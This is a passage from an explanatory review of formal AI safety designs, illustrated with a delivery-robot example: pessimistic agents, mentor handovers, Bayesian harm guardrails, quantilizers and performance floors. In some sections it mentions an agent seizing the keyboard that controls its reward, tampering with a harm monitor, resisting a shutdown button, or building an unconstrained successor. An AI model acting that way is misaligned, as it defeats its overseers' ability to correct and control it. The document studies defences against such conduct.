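| Prior weight of the truth, w(μ) | Event constant, c_E | 1 − β for a 1% failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 2^−10 | 9 × 10^−12 |
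| 1/2 | 2^−10 | 5 × 10^−6 |
| 1/2 | 2^−30 | 5 × 10^−12 |

The second row shows the effect of experience. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the agent's new prior, which could give the true model a much larger weight. But experience doesn't help with c_E, because the ratio stays fixed until E happens. A more complicated event needs a β closer to 1 however long the agent has watched.

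A β this high puts a vast number of models in the set. Suppose the robot uses a simplicity prior and the true model has gained half of the posterior weight. With 1 − β at 9 × 10^−12, the set then contains every model that fits the data equally well and has a program up to 35 bits longer than the true model's. Some of these will predict that rewards stop forever once the robot uses a lift or acts on 29 February. The robot can avoid the lift but not the date, so on its first 29 February every plan has a worst-case value of 0 and the robot hands over to the driver.

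### How the agent departs from its mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that identifying those actions takes little enough computation. This result doesn't limit how often the agent takes an action that the mentor takes only rarely. The driver has used the shortcut once in 1,000 trips, so the robot could use it every day once its plausible models agree that it is safe.

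Even a very pessimistic agent can remain distinguishable from its mentor, as a counterexample shows. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent has to match this average in the limit from every point in time, including just after it has decided on tails. Regular alternation starting with tails falls short of 3/4, because discounting gives the early 1/2 more weight than the later 1. The agent must therefore choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

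An observer who tests whether the coin is biased will eventually become 99% certain that it is. If the mentor chose every action, this would happen only with some small probability. The result is consistent with the theorem, even though the observer's certainty is itself an unprecedented event. If β is high enough for the bound to apply, the agent can bring the tally close to the threshold, and the mentor's own flip can then cross it. The same could happen with a more serious event. The theorem limits which of the two takes the last step, and a mentor who can't see how close the event is may take that step unknowingly.

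### What the theorem leaves open

The bound provides no guarantee if the agent gives the true environment zero weight. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by including every world-model that a computer can run within chosen limits on time and memory. They have to assume that the true environment can be modelled within those limits.

Detecting the event must also take little computation, because μ_E has to belong to the same set and its program must check at every step whether E has happened. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how hard a disaster is to recognise, but does not need to know how to define it. Delayed effects make detection harder. A program can easily check whether the robot has just entered a stairwell, but it may need far more computation to check whether the robot has just parked a trolley where someone will probably trip over it next week, because that requires predicting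 the future. Cohen notes in a post about the design that an action which will eventually cause E is itself an event, but perhaps not one that can be detected within the same limits.

No computer could run the agent with a rich set of models. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan does badly. If the adversary fails to find μ_E, the proof does not apply to the approximate agent.

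Even the ideal agent may not be much use, because the theorem makes it unlikely to cause any unprecedented event, including good ones such as the first delivery by lift or the first cure for a disease. Reviewing the design, Rohin Shah compared it to impact measures, which penalise large changes to the world. He questioned whether any method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Cohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

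Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That may be true, but 99% pessimism means 1 − β = 0.01, about a billion times larger than the value in the first row of the table. The argument for usefulness therefore applies to a very different agent from the one covered by the safety guarantee.

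A lower β might still prevent some disasters. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses: its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that acted on the keyboard hypothesis might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that finds both hypotheses plausible will expect seizing the keyboard to earn little under the first, so it will try to satisfy the operators instead. β only has to be high enough to keep the first hypothesis among those the agent finds plausible. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation, not as a proven result. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 successor design also hands control to a mentor in novel situations.

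### Vetoing actions with a bound on harm

The pessimistic agent uses its worst-case estimates to choose a plan. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-case estimates only to reject actions that another agent proposes. Its guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail vetoes the action if any theory that remains plausible gives a probability above a limit C.

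A theory counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is below δ × P*, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and P* is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set of plausible theories always contains the true one. The highest estimate of the probability of harm in the set is then at least as large as the true probability. This holds because, by the same gambling argument as before, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ × P* with probability at least 1 − δ. It therefore stays above α, and any theory with weight above α is plausible because the combined weight can't exceed 1.

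With a prior weight of 2^−20 and δ = 1%, α must be below about 10^−8. This is about a thousand times less demanding than the first row of the table, because the set needs to contain only the true theory, not also a variant of it in which E ends all reward. But the theories must already assign probabilities to harm. The designers need a source of data that carries information about what is harmful, though they don't have to write down a definition. Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of that source to future work.

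They also prove a simpler result for data that consist of independent samples from a fixed source. Here the guardrail uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and estimated harm. For the shortcut, suppose the favourable theory gives a 5% chance of harm and the unfavourable one 100%. The products are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the guardrail uses the unfavourable theory and vetoes the trip. With enough data, the chosen theory's estimate of harm never falls below the true risk, but the result does not establish how much data is enough. It also doesn't apply to an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the samples are then not independent.

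The accompanying experiment tested guardrails on an agent that sought high rewards in a game where high rewards caused harm. The agent chose among 10 slot-machine arms for up to 25 rounds. Each arm's average reward depended on its known features and on a hidden string of 10 binary digits. If any single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The experiment ran 10,000 games with each guardrail, including one that used the average estimate of harm across the posterior and one that was given the hidden string.

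With α near 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. In between, the guardrail performed much like the one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each of the 1,024 possible strings had equal prior weight, so the bound guaranteed nothing for α above about 0.001, which is most of this range.

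The set-up may partly explain the close result. The researchers drew the hidden string from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail used as its prior, which makes the average estimate as accurate as the evidence allows. Caution helps more when the prior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test. Even the guardrail that knew the true string failed when the limit was loose, because the limit applied to each action separately. At C = 0.1, an agent that always took a 10% risk would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds. Mitta's bridge-crossing agents had the same problem because their limit also applied to single actions.

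The way the system learns about harm creates another problem. Harm may be defined in one theory as what actually happens to people, and in another as whatever the monitoring system records. While the monitor works, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. If the monitor fails, the theory about recordings will fit the data better. With a small enough α, the set will probably contain both theories until then, so the guardrail may be able to veto the first act of tampering, provided that tampering counts as harmful under the theory about real harm. This protection may be lost after one successful act of tampering.

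### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the guardrail's estimates. The estimates would be even less trustworthy if the system producing them had goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping the system free of goals by fixing a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or by restricting it to counterfactual questions. Besides checking other systems, a Scientist AI could help researchers build more intelligent AI, which they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

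*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI predictor might learn to explain why people write what they do instead of imitating them. Before training, a program rewrites each source to distinguish "someone claimed that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe". The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given these data. It may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects never influence its training, a property the researchers call consequence invariance.

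When the predictor serves as a guardrail, the system compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a limit. If the limit allows the odds to double, the system may release an answer with a risk of up to about 0.2% when withholding has a 0.1% risk, and up to about 18% when withholding has a 10% risk.

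This guardrail, as sketched, relies on the posterior probability of harm, averaged over theories. If the bad theory has a probability of 0.1 and predicts that the shortcut will certainly cause harm, the average risk is at least 10%, whereas the earlier method puts the risk at 100% as long as the bad theory stays plausible. Caution now applies instead to whether training will produce a predictor that can be trusted at all.

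Their theorem bounds the probability that training yields a predictor which would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that these predictors are extremely rare among those that training could start from, and that, because of consequence invariance, training does not favour them. This rarity is a premise they argue for but have not measured. Coordinated errors can also arise without any hidden goal. Reward models trained by Eisenstein and colleagues made the same mistakes because they had learned from the same data, and a predictor with a blind spot could underestimate one kind of danger in every answer.

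LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit behind the project, claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off between them. This applies at most to the predictor. Whoever sets the guardrail's limit still has to choose between blocking harmless actions and allowing dangerous ones, as in the slot-machine experiment. LawZero acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor.

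The theorem also uses the probability of harm under the posterior rather than the true probability. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that follows the posterior will give the hazard a low probability, and the guardrail will allow the action. Cohen and Hutter's agent might have refused the same action just because it was new.

Much of the system still has to be built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the data but doesn't supply the program, and LawZero proposes experiments to test the theorem's assumptions. LawZero now describes the design as an idea generator paired with a neutral estimator that checks its output. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the more modest immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how an agent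 might propose a software patch and the predictor would estimate its benefits, harms and uncertainty before anyone deployed it. The paper also proposes other, partly independent checks, which could catch some dangers the predictor misses.

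## Handing control to a mentor in novel situations

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent must find the worst of a vast number of world-models at every step to decide when to hand over to its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from an agent that maximises expected reward, by changing its prior. The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the prior includes world-models that can also give −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The designer knows that the agent will never receive −L, but the agent cannot rule out that some event it has never seen will lead to it.

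The design is called Golden Handcuffs. Every real reward is near the top of a scale from −L to 1, so an agent that has come to expect such rewards has little to gain from change and much to lose. The designer could also avoid negative numbers. With L = 999, this would mean rescaling the real rewards to between 0.999 and 1 and letting the prior allow rewards down to 0.

### When the mentor takes over

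At each step, the agent calculates the highest expected value that any policy could achieve under its current beliefs. Value is a discounted average of future rewards, so it also lies between −L and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but it hands control to the mentor in two circumstances.

If the best policy has a value of −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action for that step, and the agent checks again at the next step. Real rewards are never negative, so the value can be this low only if the agent assigns some probability to negative rewards.

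The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and the mentor then stays in charge for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. These periods have to be long because a good strategy may take a while to produce results. There can be several mentors, human or automated, and the agent then picks one at random.

Suppose the delivery robot uses L = 999. On the scale from 0 to 1, always taking the corridor is worth 0.875 and always taking a harmless shortcut is worth 1. If the robot assigns probability q to the shortcut yielding −999 forever, the shortcut is worth 1 − 1,000q. The robot therefore prefers a risk-free corridor once q exceeds 1 in 8,000. It calls the driver only if every route carries a risk of about 1 in 500 or more, so much of the caution comes from the robot's own choices.

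Without the random handovers, such a robot might never discover that the shortcut is good, but the handovers take up a lot of the mentor's time at first. With γ = 0.99, around step 1 million, each step the agent controls has a 1% chance of starting a handover that lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor acts about 70% of the time. This share falls to about 26% around step 1 billion and 4% around step 1 trillion.

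### Stopping complexity as a measure of novelty

Nobody tells the agent which situations are novel, but Ebtekar and Cohen show that its prior already penalises novelty. They make this precise with stopping complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment.

A program that halts when the robot first enters a stairwell can be short. One that halts on the robot's 5,000th trip down the corridor must also contain the number 5,000. If it takes K(E) bits to recognise an event E, the stopping complexity of its nth occurrence is at most about

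K(E) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n+1)

plus a constant. Low stopping complexity means high novelty, so this limit lets an event become less novel as it recurs.

A related quantity is the stopping probability, the chance that a program made of random bits halts at this moment. Since a program can halt only once, these probabilities add up to less than 1 over the whole history. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability above 1 in 1,000, however long the agent runs. Some moments with a high stopping probability would seem unremarkable to a person. For example, a short program can count to 1,048,576 because it is 2^20, so that step is novel by this measure even if the robot is on its usual route.

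### Why the agent leaves unprecedented events to the mentor

The safety proof combines a program that predicts the world and fits everything the agent has observed with a program that halts at the present moment. The combined program predicts like the first until the second halts, then gives −L forever. It is only a fixed number of bits longer than the two together. Because every world-model that fits the history has such variants, the agent must assign −L from now on a probability p of at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability.

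The best available value is then at most 1 − (L+1)p, which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L+1). At a sufficiently novel moment, the agent therefore hands over. The same calculation applies after each action the agent might take, so the agent never chooses an action that completes a sufficiently novel event. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

the agent's own choices never bring about E before a mentor has done so. The constant C depends on the programming language behind the prior, but not on the event or the environment.

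This improves on Cohen and Hutter's 2020 result, whose proof relied on a single variant of the true world-model that predicts disaster. That proof therefore needed the true model to keep enough weight, and it allowed a small probability of failure. In the newer work, every plausible model has such variants, so the true model's weight no longer matters and the guarantee holds with certainty. The newer agent is also simpler, since the earlier one compared randomly drawn models of the mentor and the world to decide when to hand over. The 2020 result also gave no rate at which the agent's performance caught up with the mentor's.

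A larger L makes the agent wait for more precedents. If L is 1,024 times the minimum for an event, then under the theorem the agent will not cause any of the first 37 occurrences. A designer may want the agent to wait this long if a single harmless occurrence could have been luck.

The guarantee covers only events that the agent's action completes. Suppose the robot lets go of a trolley, which rolls down the stairs a minute later. If this is the first such accident, a mentor will be in charge immediately afterwards, but too late to prevent the damage. The robot has a reason to avoid accidents it foresees, since they lower its expected value, but it may not foresee this one.

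### The cost of a large L

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety handovers, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

L/(1−γ) × ln(1/w_μ)

where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. Whenever the safety trigger applies, the agent must give negative rewards in the near future a probability of at least about 1/L. None arrives, so its beliefs move towards the truth. The logarithm limits how much the agent can have left to learn, and therefore how often it can be wrong in this way.

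Their regret theorem bounds the agent's regret, which is how far its value falls short of the best mentor's from the same point in the history, or zero if the agent is better. Over T steps, the expected sum of squared regrets grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so their average goes to 0. Eventually the agent at least roughly matches every mentor almost all the time. The bound also contains a term proportional to L² × T^(2/3). Since a squared regret can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no information until T is larger than the whole bound.

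The table uses γ = 0.99, w_μ = 2^−100 and a single mentor.

| K(E) + C | Minimum L | Risk that forces a handover | Most safety handovers expected | Steps before the regret bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 2 in 1,000 | 7 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 2 in a million | 7 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 30 bits | about 10^9 | 2 in a billion | 7 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^61 |

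At one step per second, 7 × 10^9 handovers would occupy a mentor for about 230 years. This is an upper bound. The agent could come near it only if its fear of negative rewards were barely strong enough to trigger each handover, because experience corrects a stronger fear in fewer steps. The real figures may be far lower, but nobody has measured them. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether designers can find a workable balance between performance and safety.

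The assumption of 20 bits is also optimistic. That is only two and a half characters of ordinary text, and it has to cover both the constant and the event. A program that recognises from camera images that someone has been hurt would need far more bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit on handovers.

### What could still go wrong

No computer can run the ideal form of this agent either, and limiting its prior as Cohen and Hutter did would still leave it very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate this type of prior well enough for engineers to adapt existing methods. They cite the pessimistic reward models of Xu and colleagues as a sign that training can instil pessimism.

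Like its predecessor, the agent avoids good new outcomes as well as bad ones, so it may never outperform its mentors at a task where a short program can recognise success. More adventurous mentors would help if someone could show that they were safe.

Safety depends on the mentors avoiding catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in situations they would never have entered. A mentor who takes over a robot already halfway down a ramp may have no safe action left. But a mentor's task is easier than an overseer's in one respect, because a mentor needs to know one safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

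The agent plans as if it will never yield to a mentor. Some proposals for shutdown buttons similarly have the agent act as though the button did nothing, so that it has no reason to interfere with it. Such an agent may still learn that pressing the button leads people to dismantle it, and try to prevent that. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the trigger for yielding is inside the agent. They do not solve the problem that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor who then takes over the original may be unable to stop.

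### Delegating actions that might be traps

An agent that considers fewer possible environments needs fewer idealisations. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states and actions. It focuses on traps, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent repeats it, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. An agent that can learn only by acting must do badly either in this environment or in the one where the two actions are swapped.

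Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate any action to an advisor, her term for a mentor. In every state, the advisor must avoid all actions that reduce long-run value and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some positive ε, but it can otherwise be mediocre. If an environment has no traps, even an advisor that acts at random could qualify, so an agent that always delegated might perform badly.

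At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the policy that is best under it. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor.

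If the driver took the shortcut once, the robot would rule out every hypothesis in which the driver never goes there, and could then use the shortcut every day. This is an efficient way to learn, but it relies on the driver never making a fatal mistake. If the shortcut is only safe at certain times of day, the state has to include the time.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, so her agent can end up much better than its advisor. Its regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the number of times it delegates to the advisor is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon 1/(1−γ) grows from 100 steps to a million, the limit on regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. The share of steps within the horizon on which the agent needs help therefore falls about a thousandfold.

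The number of hypotheses, N, matters much more, because it multiplies the regret bound by at least N^1.5. With 1,024 hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10^18 steps. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy has also proposed a more general standard, the Hippocratic principle. An AI should not make things worse than they would have been if its user had carried on alone, judged in expectation by the user's beliefs. In her formal version, the AI's prior ranges over possible universes, each with its own user and its own account of what that user values. For any rule about when to measure the outcome, the AI must satisfy

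average over universes of max(0, value with the user alone − value with the AI) ≤ ε

Gains in one universe can't compensate for losses in another. If the driver would have used the corridor, the shortcut gains 5 with probability 0.9 and loses 35 with probability 0.1. Its expected gain is 1, but the average in the formula isn't reduced by the gains, so it is 0.1 × 35 = 3.5, and a small ε rules out the shortcut.

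The principle limits what the AI may do but not how often it can ask for help, so an AI that always delegates satisfies it trivially. Kosoy sketches a way to do better. The user repeatedly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail by various dates if they continue alone. After each report, the AI makes a short intervention, chosen from things the user might have done anyway, to improve the next report. The interventions have to be short because a report is misleading if the AI has manipulated the user. A user who expects to fail eventually, but not soon, is unlikely to be manipulated during a brief period of doing roughly what they would have done anyway.

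This is a sketch of feasibility, and it relies on good reports from the user. According to a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, people would need certain convenient habits, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success. The AI must also move through states that the user can recognise as improvements. In chess, this would exclude strong moves that look bad to a human. Kosoy accepts that such an AI would play better than its user but worse than an unconstrained program.

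The principle also gives the AI a reason to accept modification. It may resist only if it is highly confident that resisting does no harm, and it shouldn't be able to reach that confidence if the modification is beneficial and the AI's information about the user is reliable. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell's off-switch robot needs only to expect that resisting is better on average.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

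A robot in a real building rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask a mentor about each state once and remember the answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity instead of Bayesian beliefs. They represent each situation as a point in n-dimensional space. They assume that if a mentor recommends an action in one situation, taking it in a nearby situation is almost as safe as asking again, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. They call this local generalisation.

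Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The agent sees only the mentor's answers, not the probabilities.

Local generalisation alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues imagine a line divided into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help to identify it in the others. An agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps never asks in most sections and has to guess there. These small risks accumulate until, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

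The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent then runs a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and occasionally queries the mentor at random. Before acting on a prediction, the agent finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If its distance from the current situation is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. Total regret goes to 0 as the number of steps T grows, in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) apart from a logarithmic factor, and the share of steps on which the agent asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)).

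This agent only avoids catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when actions have permanent effects. Its total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of time steps, T, so its average regret and rate of asking approach 0 as T grows.

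They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows their own path. They criticise earlier work, including Cohen and Hutter's, for judging an agent only from wherever its past actions have left it. Even a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs can meet that standard. The regret theorem for Golden Handcuffs has the same weakness, although a separate safety theorem offers some protection.

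The proof reuses the result on catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and one run satisfies the bound for every set of probabilities consistent with local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a set that captures how actions change later states. The agent's effects on later states stay close enough to the mentor's for it to earn similar rewards.

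In the catastrophe part of this later paper, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Compared with the 2024 result, the agent asks less often but its regret falls more slowly. The table shows how drastically the number of dimensions affects the share of steps with a question, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
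|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

These too are worst-case rates. An agent whose situations mostly fall into a few familiar types could need to ask far fewer questions. The measure of distance must treat situations as far apart whenever they call for different actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. The agent needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't need to know how to represent situations in full.

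Both papers guarantee performance close to the mentor's, so a reckless mentor produces a reckless agent. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (*Learning When Not to Learn*, 2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Otherwise the agent follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy does well in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually with distance from that situation.

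An agent that always acts on its first step, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't help if every situation is far from the familiar one. The policy might earn a reward of 1 everywhere, or it might be disastrous at that distance, and abstaining gives the agent no information about which is true. The agent must either risk a disaster to find out or give up a possible reward of 1 on every step.

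Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of it where the evidence shows harm. The region is larger for agents that will run for longer, since they can tolerate a more harmful mistake. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, average regret goes to 0, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The agent needs no help, but abstaining must be safe. This is plausible for a delivery robot that can wait in its charging bay, but not for a car on a motorway.

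## Performance floors and quantilizers

An agent that has nobody to ask may still have a record of behaviour that worked, such as the driver's log of past trips. The designer can treat that behaviour as a baseline policy and set a hard limit on how far the agent departs from it. The limit can be a floor under the agent's total reward, or a cap on how much more often the agent takes any given action than the baseline does. A floor protects against serious mistakes during learning only if the measured reward is right, whereas a cap works even when the reward is wrong, provided the baseline rarely does anything terrible.

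### A floor under total reward

Many companies have a strategy that works reasonably well, for instance for choosing which advertisement to show each visitor. A learning algorithm would probably do better eventually, but it may lose so much while exploring that a manager shuts it down first. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, therefore require that after every round

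agent's total expected reward ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total expected reward

A manager who is willing to lose 10% sets α at 0.1. In this setting, each action's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features, and the agent has to learn the weights. An action affects only the reward in its own round.

Suppose the baseline is to take the corridor every time, for a reward of 5 per trip. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 4.5 per trip, so each corridor trip puts the robot's total reward another 0.5 above the floor. A shortcut trip with a reward of −30 would reduce that margin by 34.5, so the robot must make 69 corridor trips before it can risk one.

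The algorithm keeps a set of possible weights that contains the true ones with high probability. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then calculates what its total reward would be under the least favourable ones. If that total would still be above the floor, it takes the action. Otherwise it follows the baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the designer chooses, the total reward stays above the floor in every round.

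Kazerouni and colleagues prove that caution adds only a fixed amount to the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best action in each round. The regret from ordinary learning grows roughly as √T over T rounds, while the number of rounds spent on the baseline has a limit that doesn't depend on T. The budget can grow in proportion to T, and the possible losses from uncertainty grow only as √T, so the budget eventually covers them. The limit on baseline rounds is roughly proportional to 1/α when the baseline may already be optimal.

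The upper limit on baseline rounds can still be large. With one feature, rewards between 0 and 1, a baseline that always earns at least 0.5, α = 0.1, noise of 0.5 and a 1% failure probability, the formula gives a limit of several hundred thousand rounds if the remaining constants are 1. A real agent might need far fewer.

The effect of α also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Kazerouni and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, on which the corridor is worth 0.875 and the bad shortcut 0. The same α of 0.1 then lets the robot try the shortcut after 9 corridor trips instead of 69. A long record of good trips also permits large losses. After 10,000 corridor trips on the original scale, the robot could make 144 disastrous trips without falling below the floor, although it would presumably learn from the first few if it survived them.

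### When actions have lasting effects

In reinforcement learning, an action that looks safe for one step can still leave the agent in a bad state. Returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the budget. If the shortcut has nearly drained the robot's battery, its next corridor trip will earn less reward than the driver's would have.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider several ways to state the floor in this setting:

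- Comparing the long-run average rewards of the policies ignores the current state, so an agent could meet the condition and still do badly for a long time.
- Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even an optimal policy can have bad luck. Allowing for luck would require slack that grows as √t after t steps.
- Comparing expected rewards over everything the learning algorithm might have done is reasonable, but the agent sees only one run and cannot estimate this average well.

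They settle on a condition based on what the sequence of policies the agent has used would earn on average from the starting state. The agent can check this condition against its data. If the agent works in separate episodes that all start from the same state, the condition is the bandit floor with the value of each episode's policy in place of the value of each action.

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm plans under a favourable model of the environment and checks the plan under an unfavourable one before using it. They report regret bounds showing that this caution does not prevent efficient learning. However, they assume an ergodic environment, so the theory leaves out irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

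Every version of the floor fails if the reward is wrong. The delivery robot's proxy gives a reward of 10 for the shortcut even in the bad case. After its first attempt, the robot would record that 10, add 5.5 to its budget and have good reason to take the shortcut again. Its recorded total would stay well above the floor, while each trip would earn 35 less than the corridor under the designer's intended reward.

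### A cap on every action

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer for cases where the proxy is unreliable. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by expected utility, here the proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer with a human baseline picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. At q = 1, a quantilizer copies the baseline, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the baseline sometimes takes.

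Let b(a) be the baseline's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. An action wholly within the top fraction q gets Q(a) = b(a)/q. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most b(a)/q because only part of it lies within the top fraction. All lower-ranked actions get 0. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

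Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ b(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, and the agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to them.

No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward than a quantilizer. The guarantee must hold for every cost, including a cost of 1 on a single action a and 0 on all others, so the probability of a can be at most b(a)/q. Under these limits, an agent maximizes expected proxy reward by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

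An old objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result is that they might build a maximiser to do the job. The cap limits this risk too. A quantilizer will build one at most 1/q times as often as its baseline would, and a human delivery driver, as the baseline, would hardly ever do so.

In the corridor example, the driver takes the shortcut on 0.1% of trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the top 1% of the driver's trips, which contains all of the shortcut trips (0.1%) plus corridor trips (0.9%), so it takes the shortcut 10% of the time. Each time the shortcut is taken, the bad case has probability 0.1 and a loss of 30. The expected loss from it is 0.001 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.003 for the driver and 0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.3 for the quantilizer, which is 100 times as much.

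| q | Chance of taking the shortcut | Expected proxy reward | Expected intended reward if the shortcut is bad | Expected loss from the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.005 | 4.965 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5.05 | 4.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −30 | 3 |

In the last row, the quantilizer is a maximiser. Unlike a robot with a performance floor, a quantilizer with a fixed baseline doesn't take the shortcut more often as good results accumulate. At q = 0.01 it will still take the corridor on 90% of trips after years of perfect shortcut runs.

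### When the baseline is already dangerous

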